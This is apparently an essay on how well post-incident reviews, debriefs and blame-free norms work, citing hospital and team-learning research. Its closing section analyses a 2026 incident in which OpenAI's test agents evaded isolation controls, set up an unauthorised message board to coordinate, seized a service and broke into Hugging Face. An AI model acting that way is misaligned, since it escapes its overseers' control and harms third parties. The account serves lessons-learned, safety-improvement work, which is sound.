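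However, the trained hospitals started with two more deaths per 1,000 than the others and finished level with them, so their entire advantage equals the gap at the start:

(17 − 14) − (15 − 14) = 17 − 15 = 2

This pattern could arise because hospitals that have just had an unusually bad year tend to do better the next year, whatever they change. Matching hospitals by their earlier death rates reduces the problem but may not remove it. The further decline with each quarter of training is harder to explain this way.

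Regional directors ranked the training dates they preferred, based on how ready their hospitals were, so the hospitals were not assigned at random. If the administration had drawn lots for the dates, it could have trained the same hospitals over the same two years and had a randomised trial at little extra cost. An AI developer that plans to introduce reviews one team at a time could draw lots for the order in which teams start.

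Even if the programme saved lives, the debriefs may have contributed little. Neily and colleagues think the briefings were a key part, because they gave the team a last chance to correct a problem. Some teams, for example, discovered at a briefing that a patient was on blood thinners. Debriefs led to repairs of broken instruments and orders for spare sets, which may also have prevented harm. Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011) found in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* that complications also fell, but they studied the same programme and could not separate the effects of its parts either.

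### Debriefs after cardiac arrest

Debriefs after cardiac arrests in hospital are closer to post-incident reviews than debriefs after routine surgery are, because something has already gone badly wrong when the team starts work. Researchers can also measure the outcome at several stages. ILCOR, the international body that reviews the evidence on resuscitation, lists survival, the return of a heartbeat and the quality of chest compressions as separate outcomes, and a debrief might improve one of these and not the others.

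*Improving In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Process and Outcomes With Performance Debriefing* (Edelson, Litzinger and colleagues, 2008) reports a study at a Chicago teaching hospital with about 600 beds. The hospital's defibrillators recorded every compression and breath and prompted staff during the resuscitation. From March 2006, the researchers also invited the trainee doctors on the resuscitation teams to a weekly 45-minute debrief. The group looked at recordings of two to four resuscitations from the previous week, paying attention to what had gone wrong. The researchers compared the 123 patients treated during that year with 101 patients from the year before, when the hospital had similar defibrillators but no debriefs.

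| Measure | Before debriefs | With debriefs |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of chest compressions | 44 mm | 50 mm |
| Breaths given per minute (8 to 10 recommended) | 18 | 13 |
| Share of time without compressions | 20% | 13% |
| Patients whose circulation returned | 44.6% | 59.4% |
| Patients who survived to leave hospital | 8.9% | 7.4% |

The teams performed resuscitation better, and more patients regained a pulse for at least 20 minutes. Survival to discharge did not improve, but the study was far too small to settle the question, since only about nine patients survived in each period. Before the debriefs, about one in five patients whose circulation returned went on to leave hospital. If that ratio had held, survival would have risen from 8.9% to about 11.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 0.05 level, a study needs this many patients in each group:

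7.84 × (0.089 × 0.911 + 0.119 × 0.881) ÷ 0.030² ≈ 1,600

Edelson and colleagues had less than a tenth of that number, so their result is compatible with debriefs saving several lives a year at that hospital or saving none.

The debriefs may not account for all of the improvement in resuscitation. New international guidelines came out just before the debriefs began, and the sessions included some teaching. Of the trainees Edelson and colleagues surveyed, 38% knew the current defibrillation sequence before the sessions and 93% knew it afterwards. A reminder about the guidelines might have produced part of the gain without any discussion of cases. Most of these trainees attended no more than three sessions and often discussed someone else's case. That need not have limited the benefit, since filmed reviews worked as well as personal ones in the experiment by Ellis, Ganzach and colleagues.

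Allen and colleagues also cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Couper and others, which concluded that debriefing in critical care improves learning and team performance. Both outcomes concern what staff know and do, which is also where Edelson and colleagues found the clearest gains.

*Association Between Hospital Debriefing Practices With Adherence to Resuscitation Process Measures* linked a 2018 survey of how often hospitals across the United States debriefed to a national registry of cardiac arrests. Such a comparison can include thousands of patients, more than a single hospital could supply, but it has the same weakness as the surveys of reflexivity, because well-run hospitals may simply debrief more.

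### Reviews that never take place

Every team assigned to hold a review in an experiment holds one, but teams in the surgical trial could skip theirs. The heads of the three trained wards encouraged staff to hold a briefing and a debrief for every operation, yet 55 of the 135 teams held neither, and only 63 held a debrief. The teams blamed time pressure and the difficulty of gathering everyone right before or after surgery.

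Other hospitals have similar trouble. In *The implementation of cardiac arrest treatment recommendations in English acute NHS trusts*, a survey of the organisations that run England's public hospitals, 40 trusts (about 55%) reported holding debriefs after cardiac arrests. Most of these debriefs used no data on the quality of the resuscitation. *Implementation of Paediatric Life Support Recommendations*, a survey of staff who treat children in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, found that 42% debriefed always or in most cases after an emergency and 48% did so rarely or never. Of those who had recently attended a debrief, 91% found it helpful, so dislike of debriefs does not explain why many staff rarely held them.

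Reviews also happen late. *Cold debriefings after in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Wolfe, Wenger and Sutton, 2020) covers debriefs held more than a day after the event in an international group of hospitals that treat children. These debriefs followed a third of cardiac arrests, and half of them took place 26 days or more afterward. By then, staff may remember little beyond what is in the records.

A policy of holding reviews will therefore have a smaller effect than a review does. The average effect on performance in the studies that Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled, without the outliers, was 0.54. If teams held 47% of the reviews that their managers wanted, as in the surgical trial, and gained nothing from the ones they skipped, the policy would have an average effect of:

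0.47 × 0.54 = 0.25

This calculation assumes that the skipped reviews would have been as useful as the rest. They may have been more useful, because the busiest teams are the most likely to skip a review and may also make the most mistakes. An AI developer that wants to know whether its reviews work should first record how many it holds and how soon after each incident.

### Investigations of rare accidents

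A squadron reviews several flights a day, but an AI developer may go months between serious incidents, so its reviews may resemble accident investigations, in which people have to learn from a single unusual event.

Ron and colleagues describe work by the organisational researcher John Carroll and others, who observed reviews after accidents at nuclear power and chemical plants. Carroll's group concluded that plants learned more as they made their reviews more structured, questioned assumptions, looked for unfamiliar solutions and changed the system instead of applying a quick fix. The plants did this by involving more of their staff, letting them disagree openly, and using tools such as root cause analysis, a formal investigation that traces an adverse event to underlying causes and recommends corrective actions. A company could adopt root cause analysis without involving more staff or allowing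 open disagreement. In the invented case, it might name "engineer did not check for links" as the root cause, recommend training, and never learn that a similar deletion had happened a month before.

Allen and colleagues describe a brief version of such a review, a questionnaire that hospital staff fill in after a patient falls. The questions are meant to identify the root cause, and staff share the answers with the rest of the hospital. Sharing a written record can help other wards learn from the fall, but it can also spread a mistaken explanation.

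A review can diagnose a problem well and still change nothing. *Discerning the quality of organizational learning* uses interviews with key participants to compare two successful and two unsuccessful reviews of accidents in an elite Israeli combat unit. In the successful cases, the unit absorbed the lessons into the way it operated, which depended on winning over its members. The Army's practice of letting soldiers propose their own solutions may help for this reason. The finding also suggests a weakness in leaving investigations to a central safety team, because engineers may see no reason to follow even sensible recommendations that they had no part in reaching.

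This evidence covers only four episodes, and the people interviewed already knew how each one had turned out. Someone who remembers a review as a success may also remember it as more persuasive than it was. Carroll's criteria describe what an expert observer considers a good investigation, but they do not establish that plants meeting them had fewer accidents.

### Software incidents

The accounts of blameless post-mortems at Etsy and Google describe how engineers run them and why they value them, but not whether failures became rarer afterwards. A company could find out by recording the share of agreed fixes its teams complete on time and the number of new incidents with a cause that an earlier review had identified. It would still need a comparison, because teams that adopt post-mortems often improve their testing and monitoring in the same year. The same caution applies to figures from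 companies that sell incident-management software.

Vanessa Huerta Granda, an engineering manager at the lending company Enova, described a further difficulty with AI systems for the QCon San Francisco talk *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026). Developers update models, change prompts, and give agents new tools and permissions, so the system may already be different by the time a team has investigated an incident and acted on the lesson. This is a practitioner's argument, presented without data, but it is plausible. A new version of the model could be released during a delay of 26 days, which was typical of the late hospital debriefs.

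Some lessons would survive such a change better than others. In the invented case, requiring the deletion tool to check locations after following links would protect customers whichever model used the tool. A prompt reworded to make the current model more careful might stop working after the next update. Teams could ask whether each fix depends on the model behaving as it does today.

### From what teams do to what happens

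Putting the hospital results on the same scale as the experiments helps to explain why the two kinds of evidence seem to disagree. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient's circulation returned, researchers can convert an odds ratio into an approximate effect size. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the odds ratio compares them between two groups. The formula is:

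d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π

Edelson and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.83 for the return of circulation, after adjusting for differences between patients. The natural log of that ratio is 0.604, so d is 0.604 × 0.551 = 0.33. The table lists approximate effects for the three hospital studies, with positive numbers for improvements.

| Outcome | Study | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of chest compressions | Edelson and colleagues | 0.60 |
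| Speed of surgery | Vashdi and colleagues | 0.35 |
| Return of circulation | Edelson and colleagues | 0.33 |
| Deaths within 30 days of surgery | Neily and colleagues | 0.07 |
| Adverse events in surgery | Vashdi and colleagues | 0.00 |
| Survival to discharge after cardiac arrest | Edelson and colleagues | −0.11 |

The largest effect, on how staff carried out a task, is close to the 0.54 from Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's studies, most of which measured performance in simulations. Effects on patients' outcomes are smaller or absent. Field studies and experiments may therefore both show that reviews help people do a task better. Their results differ because hospitals also measure outcomes that depend on much else, such as how ill the patient was. A small effect can still matter, since the 0.07 for deaths after surgery corresponds to about two lives saved per 1,000 operations.

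None of these estimates isolates the effect of the debriefs. The surgical trial combined them with briefings, the veterans' hospitals added training and coaching, and the Chicago hospital added lessons on new guidelines. Only the surgical trial used random assignment, with only nine wards.

An AI developer would have an even harder time measuring the effect on its own serious incidents. Suppose it has 12 a year and reviews cut them to nine. If incidents occur independently of one another, the number of years of records it needs, both before and after it introduces reviews, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change is:

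7.84 × (12 + 9) ÷ (12 − 9)² ≈ 18

It could learn much sooner by counting near misses. With 240 a year, a fall to 180 would show up after about 11 months in each period:

7.84 × (240 + 180) ÷ (240 − 180)² ≈ 0.9

Vashdi and colleagues counted minor irregularities partly for this reason. Hospital records miss many of them, because staff often don't record harmless errors and worry about legal liability, so the researchers put an observer in the operating room. A company that relies on its engineers to report near misses has no such observer, so a fall in reports may only mean that engineers have stopped making them.

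## Does safety from blame change what is learned

A company that counts near misses may find that its best teams report the most. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer drug errors, but found that they had more.

Blame could keep people from reporting and discussing their mistakes, make them do their work less well, or make the reviews they do hold less useful. Each possibility needs its own kind of evidence, and researchers have studied some much more than others.

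### Whether people report and discuss mistakes

Edmondson drew eight units at random from two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by checking patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Depending on the unit, they found between 2.3 and 23.7 harmful or potentially harmful errors for every 1,000 days of patient care. Edmondson also surveyed 289 staff, of whom 159 replied. Investigators tended to find more errors in units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly (a correlation of 0.74).

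Her explanation is that investigators mostly count the errors that staff are willing to reveal. If an open unit makes 10 errors and discloses 8, while a fearful unit makes 15 and discloses 3, the fearful unit looks safer even though it is more dangerous.

Two further results support this. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that also showed up in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error counts, except for one unit. The manager of the most open unit thought it essential not to punish people for errors. On the most authoritarian unit, one nurse felt that her manager had put her "on trial" after she harmed a patient.

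But with only eight units, the true correlation behind the observed 0.31 could lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the contrast with 0.79 may be chance. The survey item closest to blame was "If you make a mistake in this unit it is held against you". Units whose staff disagreed with it had more recorded errors, but the correlation was only 0.44 and not statistically significant. Edmondson also concedes that she could not separate the errors a unit made from those it disclosed. Her study is better evidence that managers cannot trust a low error count than that punishment stops staff from reporting errors.

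People may stay silent about their errors even when a rule protects them from punishment. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson says that errors also bring up shame, and that people want to look good, be accepted and win promotion. A company that promises not to dismiss engineers for admitting mistakes still can't guarantee that their colleagues will think as well of them afterwards.

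Later surveys fit her explanation. *Psychological safety* (Capezio, Barends and colleagues, 2024) reviews 89 workplace studies for the CIPD, a British professional body for human resources staff. In one survey it cites, people who felt safer reported more incidents. The correlation was higher for incidents they were involved in (0.36) than for incidents they had only observed (0.22). Fear of blame would produce this pattern, since people have more to lose by reporting themselves.

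Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company to test a longer chain, in which safety encourages discussion and discussion improves performance. She asked team members how safe they felt and how often the team sought feedback, talked about errors and took time to improve its way of working. The questions about improvement resemble those in the reflexivity questionnaire. People outside the team who received or observed its work rated its performance, so the ratings did not depend on the team's opinion of itself.

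Safety accounted for 63% of the variation in learning behaviour when members rated that behaviour and 35% when outsiders did. Teams with more learning behaviour also performed better. Teams that scored one point higher on safety scored 0.67 points higher on performance, on average. When Edmondson controlled for learning behaviour, that difference fell to 0.25, which could easily be due to chance. We would expect this if safety helps mainly by getting teams to reflect.

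However, 51 teams are too few to rule out a direct effect. A rough calculation from Edmondson's figures gives a plausible range of −0.4 to 0.9 for that effect. She also did not test whether the same amount of discussion helps safe teams more, which is b3 in the regression. And because she observed how safe teams felt but did not change it, teams may have felt safer because they were successful.

Evidence from many more teams supports the same conclusion. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. Among teams, psychological safety had a corrected correlation of 0.52 with learning behaviour and 0.50 with sharing information. The link with reflexivity may be weaker. Capezio and colleagues list one study of it, which found a correlation of 0.23, so safety accounted for about 5% of the variation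 in how much people reflected. Capezio and colleagues also rate most of this literature as weak, because most researchers surveyed people once. Only eight of the 89 studies earned one of their three highest grades.

### Policies and managers

None of these studies compares the same teams under punitive and non-punitive policies. They measure how safe people feel. In *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, Liu, Ein and colleagues (2024) found that all 217 studies they examined relied on self-reports.

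Managers seem to matter a good deal to how much teams learn. *When Leadership Powers Team Learning* (Koeslag-Kreunen, Van den Bossche and colleagues, 2018) pooled 43 studies and found that leadership explained 18% of the variation. Leaders who encouraged and supported their members helped in every kind of work examined, while those who concentrated on structuring and monitoring the task helped only in fairly routine work, such as production.

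The effect of wider company policy is less clear. *A Meta-Analytic Literature Review on Organization-Level Drivers of Team Learning* (2020), which covers 4,778 teams, reports a moderate correlation between organisational culture and team learning. This could mean that a good company culture helps teams learn, or that teams that learn well improve the company's culture.

Some experimental evidence suggests that leaders can create psychological safety. Capezio and colleagues cite a randomised study in which leaders gave some teams goals about mastering the task, so that members would treat unsolved problems as challenges instead of worrying about being judged. This raised psychological safety by 0.78 standard deviations. A facilitator who opens a review by asking what the group can learn, instead of how well it did, has a similar aim.

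MedPath's *Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes a hospital trial that looks at reporting directly. The programme, for 20 nursing units with about 1,980 nurses at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, includes asking nurses for their input and educating them about reporting. The researchers set out to measure both how often important medication incidents happen and how often nurses report them. An AI developer that introduces a new reporting rule should also measure both. It could search a random sample of the agent's logs for unreported incidents each month to see whether a rise in reports means more failures or more candour. But the trial tests encouragement to report, so it can't show what happens when a hospital lifts a threat of punishment.

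### How well people work under threat

Safe teams also perform better. Frazier and colleagues found a corrected correlation of 0.29 between psychological safety and task performance, from 33 samples with 2,802 teams. Converting it in the same way as the survey results on reflexivity gives the gap between teams one standard deviation above the average in safety and teams one standard deviation below it:

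d = 2 × 0.29 ÷ √(1 − 0.29²) = 0.61

Most of this gap could come from reflection. If safety helped performance only by getting teams to reflect, the correlation between safety and performance would equal the product of two others, the one between safety and reflection and the one between reflection and performance. Frazier and colleagues' figure for learning behaviour is 0.52, and Yin and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis put the link between reflexivity and performance at 0.50:

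0.52 × 0.50 = 0.26

That is close to 0.29, which leaves little for a direct effect to explain. The calculation is rough because learning behaviour is broader than reflexivity, and because a good manager could produce safety, reflection and performance together.

The results for individuals should be read with more caution. The overall correlation with task performance was 0.43, but it was 0.07 in studies that measured performance objectively and 0.40 in studies that relied on someone's opinion. It was also lower in unpublished studies (0.19) than in published ones (0.54). The correlation also varied with national culture. It was 0.78 in countries where people strongly dislike uncertainty, such as Germany and Japan, though this came from four samples, and 0.29 in the other group, which includes the United States and China. For teams, the type of measure made no significant difference.

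Experiments give firmer evidence that hostility itself does harm. *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (Riskin, Erez and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 24 teams, each made up of one doctor and two nurses from newborn intensive care units in four Israeli hospitals. Each team treated a mannequin representing a premature baby whose condition was rapidly getting worse. The experimenter told the teams that an American expert on team reflexivity would watch them by webcam, but the expert's messages were recordings.

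The researchers randomly assigned 13 teams to hear the expert say that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel" and later that staff like those he had observed there "wouldn't last a week" in his department. The other 11 teams heard neutral remarks. Three judges, who did not know which teams had heard the insults, scored videos of the sessions from 1 to 5.

| | Neutral remarks | Rude remarks | Gap in standard deviations |
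|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.18 | 2.65 | 0.66 |
| Procedures | 3.26 | 2.77 | 0.71 |

Two rude messages from a stranger lowered these teams' performance by at least as much as a review typically raises it (0.54). The estimate is imprecise because there were only 24 teams, but they were randomly assigned, so it is hard to explain the gap by anything other than the rudeness.

The insulted teams also shared less information and asked one another for less help. Teams that shared less tended to make worse diagnoses, and teams that asked for less help tended to perform procedures worse. This evidence is weaker because the same judges scored both treatment and teamwork, with only one item each for sharing and help-seeking. A judge who admired a team's treatment may have scored its cooperation generously. Riskin and colleagues write in their discussion that rudeness explained 52% of the variation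 in diagnostic performance, but that figure comes from a model that also includes sharing and help-seeking, and rudeness alone explained 10%.

Other experiments have also found that incivility can cause serious mistakes. *Kindness Isn't Just about Being Nice* describes one by Katz and colleagues, in which trainee anaesthetists had to deal with hidden bleeding during a simulated operation. Of those who worked with a polite surgeon, 91% passed, compared with 64% of those who saw the surgeon being rude to the nurses, though never to the trainees themselves. According to *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing*, a trial by Johnson and colleagues (2020) found no overall difference in scores between nurses who had and had not experienced incivility before a simulated resuscitation. But 66% of the teams exposed to incivility made the major error of giving two shocks against protocol,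 while none of the other teams did.

Riskin's group later repeated its result and tried two remedies. In the findings quoted in gutsandgrowth's medical blog post *How Rudeness Affects Performance in Medicine (and probably elsewhere)*, training staff to avoid the distraction offset most of the harm, whereas a narrative exercise after the rudeness had no significant effect. This is a small reason to doubt that a reflective conversation can repair the damage after a manager loses their temper.

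None of these experimenters punished anyone for a mistake. The visiting expert insulted a country's doctors, not the work of the people listening. Blame is more personal and may last for months, so it could do more harm. But people who expect to answer for their decisions might also take more care. The experiments are most relevant to the hours after an incident, when the engineers who may have caused it are often also trying to contain it.

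### Training that welcomes errors

Researchers have also tested training that treats errors as useful instead of blaming people for them. In error management training, people learn a task by exploring it with little guidance, and the trainer tells them to expect errors, with slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) pooled 24 studies with 2,183 participants, in which error management training beat other methods by an average of 0.44 standard deviations.

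Less than half of that gain comes from a friendlier attitude to errors. Many of the comparison groups followed step-by-step instructions, so they also had no chance to explore. When the comparison group explored freely but heard nothing encouraging about errors, the advantage was only 0.19. This small effect is the best estimate of what the friendlier attitude adds by itself.

The method worked best where people had to handle something new. Its advantage was 0.80 on tasks that differed in structure from the training and 0.20 on similar ones, with no significant gain during the training itself. A company should therefore not expect a tolerant approach to help at once, but it may help in the next incident, which will probably differ from the last. In 21 of the 24 studies, people were learning to use software or search a database, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, and none of the studies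 involved a mistake like deleting a customer's files.

Keith and Frese (2005), in *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training*, found that trainees learned to control their frustration and to plan, monitor and evaluate their own progress. Planning, monitoring and evaluating are forms of individual reflection, so a relaxed attitude to errors may work partly by making people think about them. Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues (2003), in *Integrating Errors into the Training Process*, randomly assigned 87 people to three ways of learning a computer program. Those who explored with encouragement did better than both those who followed instructions and those who explored without encouragement.

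The type of work probably matters too. Sanner and Bunderson (2015), in *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough*, pooled 51 studies and argue that the value of psychological safety depends on how knowledge-intensive a team's task is, meaning how much complexity, creativity and interpretation it involves. Of the 20 papers they found proposing a link between safety and team learning, 17 assumed that the link was the same everywhere. Investigating why an agent followed a link into a shared drive is clearly knowledge-intensive, so safety should matter for an AI developer's engineers. Staff who follow a fixed script for restoring backups may benefit less from it.

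### Whether blame spoils a review

To test whether blame makes reviews less effective, a study would need teams with and without reviews at both high and low safety from blame. None of the studies described here has all four groups. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's averages for reviews cannot answer the question either, because their definition of a review excluded punitive meetings.

Riskin and colleagues inadvertently came close to testing whether insulted teams learn less from reflecting. After the simulation, all their teams reviewed their work in a workshop and looked for improvements, but the judges scored only the simulation. The researchers could have tested this by withholding the workshop from half the teams in each group and then scoring a second case, but they would have needed far more than 24 teams.

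Bazarova and Hancock had groups of three make two decisions while communicating by computer. They told every group that it had failed at the first decision, whether or not it had, and led members to attribute the failure to themselves, to other members, to the whole group or to circumstances. The explanation affected how the groups worked and how well they did on the second decision. A review's conclusion about who was at fault can therefore affect what the team does next. But every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether having one was better than having none, and participants risked nothing worse than embarrassment.

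Surveys offer hints. Capezio and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Harvey and others in which teams that were keen to learn did so only when psychological safety was high. That would fit the view that blame can cancel a benefit entirely, though keenness to learn is an attitude and not a review. Capezio and colleagues also write that several good styles of leadership have their effects only where employees feel safe, but they describe safety as something that "moderates and/or mediates" these relationships. If good leaders get results by making people feel safe, then safety is the means by which leadership helps, not a condition that determines whether it helps. Surveys such as Zhang and You's cannot settle the question either, because researchers running them cannot assign teams to be reflective or afraid.

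### Why the decisive experiment is so large

A trial of reviews against no reviews is manageable. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 0.05 level, the number of teams across two equal groups is:

teams = 4 × 7.84 ÷ d²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting the effect. If d is 0.55, close to the effect for reviews of whole teams in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's studies, the trial needs about 104 teams.

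To test whether blame spoils reviews, the researcher compares two gains, one among safe teams and one among teams exposed to blame. Each gain is itself a difference between two averages, so the result contains the random error of four averages, and each average now comes from a quarter of the teams instead of half. The formula becomes:

teams = 16 × 7.84 ÷ (difference between the two gains)²

| What the trial should detect | Difference to detect | Teams needed |
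|---|---|---|
| Reviews improve performance | 0.55 | 104 |
| Blame removes the whole benefit | 0.55 | 415 |
| Blame halves the benefit | 0.275 | 1,660 |

Jarrett's experiment, one of the larger ones on reviews, had 123 teams. A trial with 1,660 teams of four would need 6,640 participants. Splitting 104 teams into the four groups would give about a 29% chance of detecting that blame removes the benefit entirely. Several trials of that size could miss the effect, and readers might wrongly conclude that blame is harmless.

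Another obstacle, besides size, is that the experimenter has to make half the participants believe they will be penalized for what they admit. An ethics board would probably allow this only in a mild form, and few companies would let a researcher choose at random which employees to discipline.

The trial could be smaller if researchers scored every team on a first task. If those scores had a correlation of 0.7 with later ones, adjusting for them would cut the numbers needed roughly in half, to about 210 and 850. A company could also vary the protection instead of the threat. It could draw lots to decide which reviews begin with a written promise that nobody will use participants' statements against them, then compare how many unreported incidents come up. No employee would be worse off than under the existing policy. But because every team would hold a review, the company would learn only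 what the promise adds to disclosure and could not measure how much the reviews improve performance.

### The case for feeling responsible

The strongest challenge to blameless reviews comes from research on how people explain their failures. Myers, Staats and Gino (2014) argue in *'My Bad!'* that people learn more from a failure when they accept responsibility for it than when they attribute it to something outside their control. A blameless post-mortem can make it easy to attribute a failure to external causes. If the group concludes that "the process failed", its members may see no reason to change their own habits.

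A natural reply is that accepting responsibility is different from receiving blame. People who expect punishment have the most reason to look for an outside cause. In the invented case, the engineer accepted responsibility by admitting to the earlier deletion, and would have been less likely to admit it if that had meant losing a promotion. On this view, a review should be specific about who decided what and why it seemed right, without attaching a penalty. This is harder than blaming a person or the process, and a facilitator anxious to protect people's feelings may avoid it.

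People also struggle to learn from their own failures even when nobody threatens them. KC, Staats and Gino (2012) found that cardiac surgeons struggled to learn from their own failures, but that their earlier successes and other people's failures helped. Eskreis-Winkler's *Oops!* describes an experiment in which more than 300 telemarketers answered ten customer service questions, each with two possible answers. Learning that one answer was wrong also revealed the right one, so failure and success carried the same information, but the telemarketers who failed learned less. *You Think Failure is Hard?*, a review of what stops people learning from failure, adds that the information in a failure is often good enough to predict success.

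If people turn away from their own failures because failing hurts, a blame-free norm solves only part of the problem. Other people's failures may be easier to learn from. Keith and Frese describe a study by Joung and others in which firefighters were trained with stories based on real incidents. Those who discussed stories in which the commander made errors later spotted more problems in new scenarios than those who discussed successes. This fits the finding by Ellis, Ganzach and colleagues that a filmed review worked as well as a personal one.

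Psychological safety may also help less once people have enough of it. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), in *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, describe its relationship with performance as nonlinear, and Cangiano (2026) has proposed a framework for its "dark side". Suppose a frightened team scores 40, a moderately safe one 52 and a very safe one 53. A straight line fitted to these scores would show a gain of 6.5 points per step, although the actual gains are 12 and 1. If the real relationship has this shape, a company where people fear their managers should expect more from reducing blame than Frazier and colleagues' average implies, while one where people already speak freely should expect very little.

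Safety does not give people a reason to learn, either. Sanner and Bunderson distinguish between believing it is safe to speak up and caring about the result. A team that feels safe may still hold dull reviews if nobody expects the company to act on them. This weakens the case for relying on a blame-free norm alone, but it does not justify punishment. Edmondson says that psychological safety does not mean "a careless sense of permissiveness".

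### A verdict on each route

Blame probably keeps people from disclosing mistakes. The survey evidence is consistent, and the hospital study shows why a manager who looks only at error counts would miss the problem. It remains uncertain how much a change of policy would help, since managers' conduct and ordinary shame also keep people quiet.

Hostility makes people perform worse, at least for the next hour. This is the only one of the three claims with randomised evidence, but the experiments tested insults in hospital simulations, not months of worry about a disciplinary hearing. The direct effect of a generally safe climate seems much smaller than the harm from open rudeness.

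Whether blame makes reviews less effective is an open question. The results are compatible with reviews failing completely where people are afraid, with reviews working just as well there, and even with Tetlock's view that some accountability sharpens thinking. A company therefore should not defend a blame-free norm by claiming that reviews are useless without one. A better argument is that without the norm, the company would never hear about some incidents and so could not learn from them.

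## What AI developers' published reviews show

A blame-free norm can encourage staff to report incidents they would otherwise hide. But even staff who hide nothing can fail to get a warning to the people who could act on it, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published reviews of their failures. They write these for customers, regulators and competitors as well as their staff, and may discuss the failures more frankly in private, so something missing from a published review may still exist inside the company. The published reviews are still the best evidence outsiders have of how AI developers learn from failure.

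### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got around the controls that isolated them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, along with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had intended most of its agents to work alone, in both training and tests, and had cut many of them off from the internet. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note on a shared internal service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unauthorised message board. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.

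On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and recognised that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' activity overloaded the service and crashed it on 4 July. On 5 July, the Sunday of a holiday weekend, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' access, and had a rebuilt version running within hours. By the end of 6 July they had closed the weakness the agents had used. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

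OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service went live, and had a new message board by that afternoon. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents only on 20 July, after a security alert the day before.

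### What a review at each point could have changed

Any account of how reviews would have changed the summer is inference. A review in late May would have needed to include the team that saw the message board, the researchers training the models, and the security staff. The Army's first review question, what was meant to happen, had a clear answer because OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate or go online.

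A review could probably have achieved the most at this point, because OpenAI was still training the model that later led the attack. OpenAI found afterwards that unauthorised communication and probing of the computer systems around the agents had increased during a training run that contributed to that model, and that the training had reinforced the probing. Acting in May might have changed the model's behaviour as well as closing a security gap.

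A review might also have shown why the agents were looking for workarounds. In May, some of their tasks depended on files they could not reach. In July, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Repairing or removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for stopping when they met one, might have removed much of the motive. But in May, a busy team may have seen the behavior as a curiosity that didn't need a meeting.

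By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the on-call responders knew about the message board in the hacking test, and the other team knew that something similar had happened a month earlier. If the two groups had met, they could have recognised a pattern. Schippers and colleagues describe this problem of unshared information within a single team, but here it occurred between teams.

The case for a review is strongest on 5 and 6 July. The responders repaired the fault and restarted the tests, which is single-loop learning. In a double-loop review, they would have asked whether to run a hacking test at all in an environment where agents had just taken over a service. The review would probably not have found the separate weakness that the agents used on 8 July, which nobody had yet discovered, but it could have delayed the restart.

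OpenAI could also have extended its automated monitoring to the agents in these tests. The monitors were already checking the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of the company's internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

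Hindsight makes all these decisions look worse. On 27 June the responders saw agents behaving like hackers in a hacking test, and to judge the responders fairly we would need to know how many similar alerts had been harmless. OpenAI is inconsistent about the early signals, writing in the technical report that they "could have" triggered an earlier response and in the shorter account that they "should have".

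We would also need to know what the staff were thinking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. A blameless post-mortem would start with that reasoning. Mowshowitz also writes that the team in May decided not to intervene or tell its superiors, but OpenAI reports only that the team observed the activity. If the team reported it and nobody responded, OpenAI needs to change how it handles warnings. If the team did not think it worth reporting, staff need to know what to report.

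### OpenAI's promised changes

OpenAI lists four changes to its incident response. The right-hand column is inference about where each might have helped.

| Promised change | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Triggers that tie each level of severity to a required response | Late May, since the triggers will cover unauthorised coordination between agents |
| A procedure for passing on whatever monitors or employees notice | Late May, by getting the team's observation to security leaders |
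| A list of the teams that must take part in a response | 5 and 6 July, when alignment researchers could have explained why the message board mattered |
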